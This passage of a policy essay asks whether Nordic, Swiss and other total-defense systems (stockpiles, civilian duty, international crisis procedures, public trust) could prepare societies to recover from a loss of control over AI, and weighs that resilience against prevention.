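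The United States' 2025 AI Action Plan also leaves gaps in coverage and open questions about authority, according to the think tank CNAS (2025). Rules on reporting serious AI incidents have applied in California since January 2026 and in Europe since August 2026. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that a report is useful only if the agency that receives it can trace the cause, contain the system and repair the damage.

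Finally, countries would need international agreements. Finland cannot cut the power to a data center in Virginia, whatever its own laws allow. Negotiating a treaty during a crisis would take too long, so the think tank Chatham House suggests that international organizations prepare procedures they can activate themselves. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, already has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis and could extend them to financial shocks caused by AI. A United Nations office could write procedures for other incidents.

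Countries could begin by exchanging scenarios and contact lists. The scenarios contain no secret intelligence, so even cautious governments should be able to share them. An agreement to shut down data centers would be much harder to reach, because each government would worry that others were leaving theirs on.

### Do people trust the state enough?

A government can buy radios and pass a law in a few years. But rationing, staying off the phone network and closing businesses on government orders all depend on public cooperation. Nordic and Swiss planners may be able to count on more cooperation than planners elsewhere.

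In an OECD survey from late 2023, 62% of people in Switzerland reported high or moderately high trust in their national government. The figure was 47% in Finland and 43% in Sweden, compared with an average of 39% across 30 countries. Sweden runs a total defense system with trust only slightly above average, so such a system evidently doesn't require exceptional trust in the government of the day. In the United States, 17% told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time, but Pew's question differs too much from the OECD's for a direct comparison.

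Ukraine's experience suggests that trust in other institutions can be enough when few people trust the government. In December 2023, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 26% of Ukrainians trusted the government, while 96% trusted the armed forces. Mayors, volunteers and soldiers kept working anyway. Another country could give tasks to whichever organizations its people trust, such as fire services or churches.

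Finns are also unusually willing to defend their country. Since 2022, around 80% have said in surveys for a Finnish government advisory board that Finns should take up arms if Finland is attacked, even if the outcome is uncertain. When Gallup International asked people in late 2023 whether they themselves would fight for their country, 32% in the EU countries surveyed and 41% in the United States said yes. It is easier to say that others should fight than to promise to fight oneself, which may explain part of the difference.

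These polls are a weak guide to recovery after a loss of control over AI. Many people who would refuse to carry a rifle might be willing to repair a pump or look after a neighbor. Others who would fight Russians might not accept that a computer program they had never seen was reason enough to go a month without internet. Pollsters could ask people directly whether they would do these things.

### Who carries the burden?

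Conscription falls mostly on young men. Finnish men serve for 165, 255 or 347 days, usually at around 19 or 20, and women may volunteer. Swiss men who don't serve generally pay a tax of 3% of their taxable income for several years. Sweden calls up both sexes but takes only a small part of each age group. Denmark extended its military draft to women in 2025.

In wartime, the burden of military service can fall more on older men. Ukraine drafts men aged 25 to 60, and it lowered the minimum age from 27 in 2024. Women with medical training have to register, but the state does not draft women in general.

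Drafting mainly young men makes little sense for recovering from a failure of AI. A country would need nurses, most of whom are women, and people who learned their jobs before computers did much of the work. Many of those people are over 60. A retired engineer who once ran a power station by hand could be more useful than a healthy 20-year-old who has only used a screen. Sweden's civilian duty is closer to what is needed, since it covers both sexes up to the age of 70. A country copying these models for AI could start with a voluntary register of retired specialists, which would cost little.

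### Soldiers, households and who is responsible

Some people object that total defense militarizes society. It brings defense into schools and workplaces and can make refusal to take part look disloyal. Finland's treatment of conscientious objectors supports the objection. Their civilian service lasts 347 days, more than twice as long as the shortest military service, which Amnesty International has called punitive. Men who refuse both can be sentenced to about half a year in prison.

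Defenders can rightly point out that most of total defense is ordinary civilian work, and that Finland, Sweden and Switzerland have remained free countries throughout, but this doesn't justify punishing objectors. For AI, a country could avoid this problem by copying the grain stocks, repair crews and industry pools and leaving out conscription altogether. It would have fewer trained people and would have to pay more of them. Keeping the response under civilian control also has a practical advantage, because an army in charge might be too quick to treat an AI accident as an attack by another country.

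Another objection is that these systems shift the state's duties onto households. Thomas and colleagues want Americans to keep 14 days of supplies instead of the usual three, but acknowledge that many families can't afford a stockpile. At an assumed $5 per person per day, two weeks' food for a family of four costs $280, and the family needs somewhere to store it. People who live from one electronic payment to the next would be worst off in a long failure and are least able to prepare.

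The usual answer to this objection is that people who can manage alone leave more help for those who can't. That is true only if the state provides the help, for example by keeping supplies in poor neighborhoods. The objection also applies to Jackson's advice that people limit what AI agents can do with their bank accounts. Customers can take some precautions, but the companies that build and sell the agents know far more about how the agents fail. Jackson accepts that repairing the damage may be up to those companies.

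### Attempts to copy the models

Singapore shows that a country can copy total defense successfully. It introduced its own version in 1984, drawing on the Swedish and Swiss models, and added "digital defence" in 2019. But it already had conscription and a powerful central government. Taiwan has moved quickly on a smaller part of the model, issuing three updated civil defense handbooks since 2022 for its nearly 10 million registered households.

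The European Commission is trying to spread parts of the Nordic approach across the EU. Its Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 followed a report by Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland. The strategy has 30 main actions, including more stockpiling, preparedness lessons in schools and minimum standards for essential services. It covers all kinds of hazards and, like Finland, encourages people to be able to manage on their own for 72 hours.

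Member states are responsible for most of the work, and they start from very different positions. *European Defence Readiness* (Kancs 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, finds that the Nordic countries have strong resilience by world standards, while several southern European countries are weaker. It also simulates a complete end to trade with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and finds that reducing dependence on them gradually beforehand costs much less than a sudden break. The same is probably true of dependence on AI, though the study doesn't cover it.

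CNA proposes a more ambitious national "total defense" plan for the United States, based on foreign models. Its study covers 11 areas, from supply chains to mass evacuation, and focuses mainly on attacks by other countries. Some of its advice would apply to AI almost unchanged, such as preparing for long power cuts and for hacked or fake official accounts.

The American plan would face serious obstacles:

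- Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act in 1994, and emergency managers have since concentrated on natural disasters.
- States, not the federal government, hold most of the relevant powers, including the power to order evacuations.
- Only between 30% and 70% of people obey mandatory evacuation orders.
- Companies own most critical infrastructure, and the government generally can't command them in an emergency.

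Neither the EU nor the US federal government can simply order local authorities to build a system like Finland's. Decentralization could become a strength, as it is in Switzerland, if states and cities had their own stocks and practiced using them. The United States has a special responsibility because many of the largest AI data centers are on its territory. It could probably do more than any of the four total defense countries to shut down an uncontrolled AI, but its people may be less ready to live with the consequences of a shutdown.

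A government that wants to copy these models would first need to know how prepared it is. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring how vulnerable a society is, how well it could cope with a shock, and how well it is adapting for the longer term. They tried this on Australia and found several weaknesses, including in stockpiles for health emergencies. But they couldn't say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Their trial covered cyber, chemical and biological attacks, so someone would still have to design a version for loss of control.

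### Would resilience take effort away from prevention?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become central. They would treat alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as one of many defenses. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society can't rely on every developer being careful.

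*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for looking beyond controls on AI systems themselves. As Gandhi and colleagues summarize the reasoning, cheaper training will let more people deploy powerful systems without safeguards, and controls at a few leading companies will achieve less.

People who consider extinction likely may worry that preparing for recovery draws money and attention away from prevention. In their view, if an AI could kill everyone, a ministry that spends its time on backup payments is neglecting the more important problem. Jackson insists that prevention is necessary, but argues for resilience as well because prevention won't stop every accident. Kapoor and colleagues also want both.

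Preparing for recovery competes with alignment research less than it seems to, because the two need different people. Recovery depends on people like farmers who store grain and electricians who practice manual switching. But the two do compete for ministers' attention, which was scarce in Sweden even when civil defense was the only subject.

A more serious danger is that a well-prepared government becomes careless. Suppose preparation halves the harm from a survivable AI disaster, and the government then tolerates AI systems that are twice as likely to cause one. The expected harm from survivable disasters is the same as before. If those systems are also twice as likely to cause extinction, a harm no stockpile can reduce, everyone is worse off. Governments should therefore not loosen limits on what AI developers may build and release just because they have stockpiled supplies.
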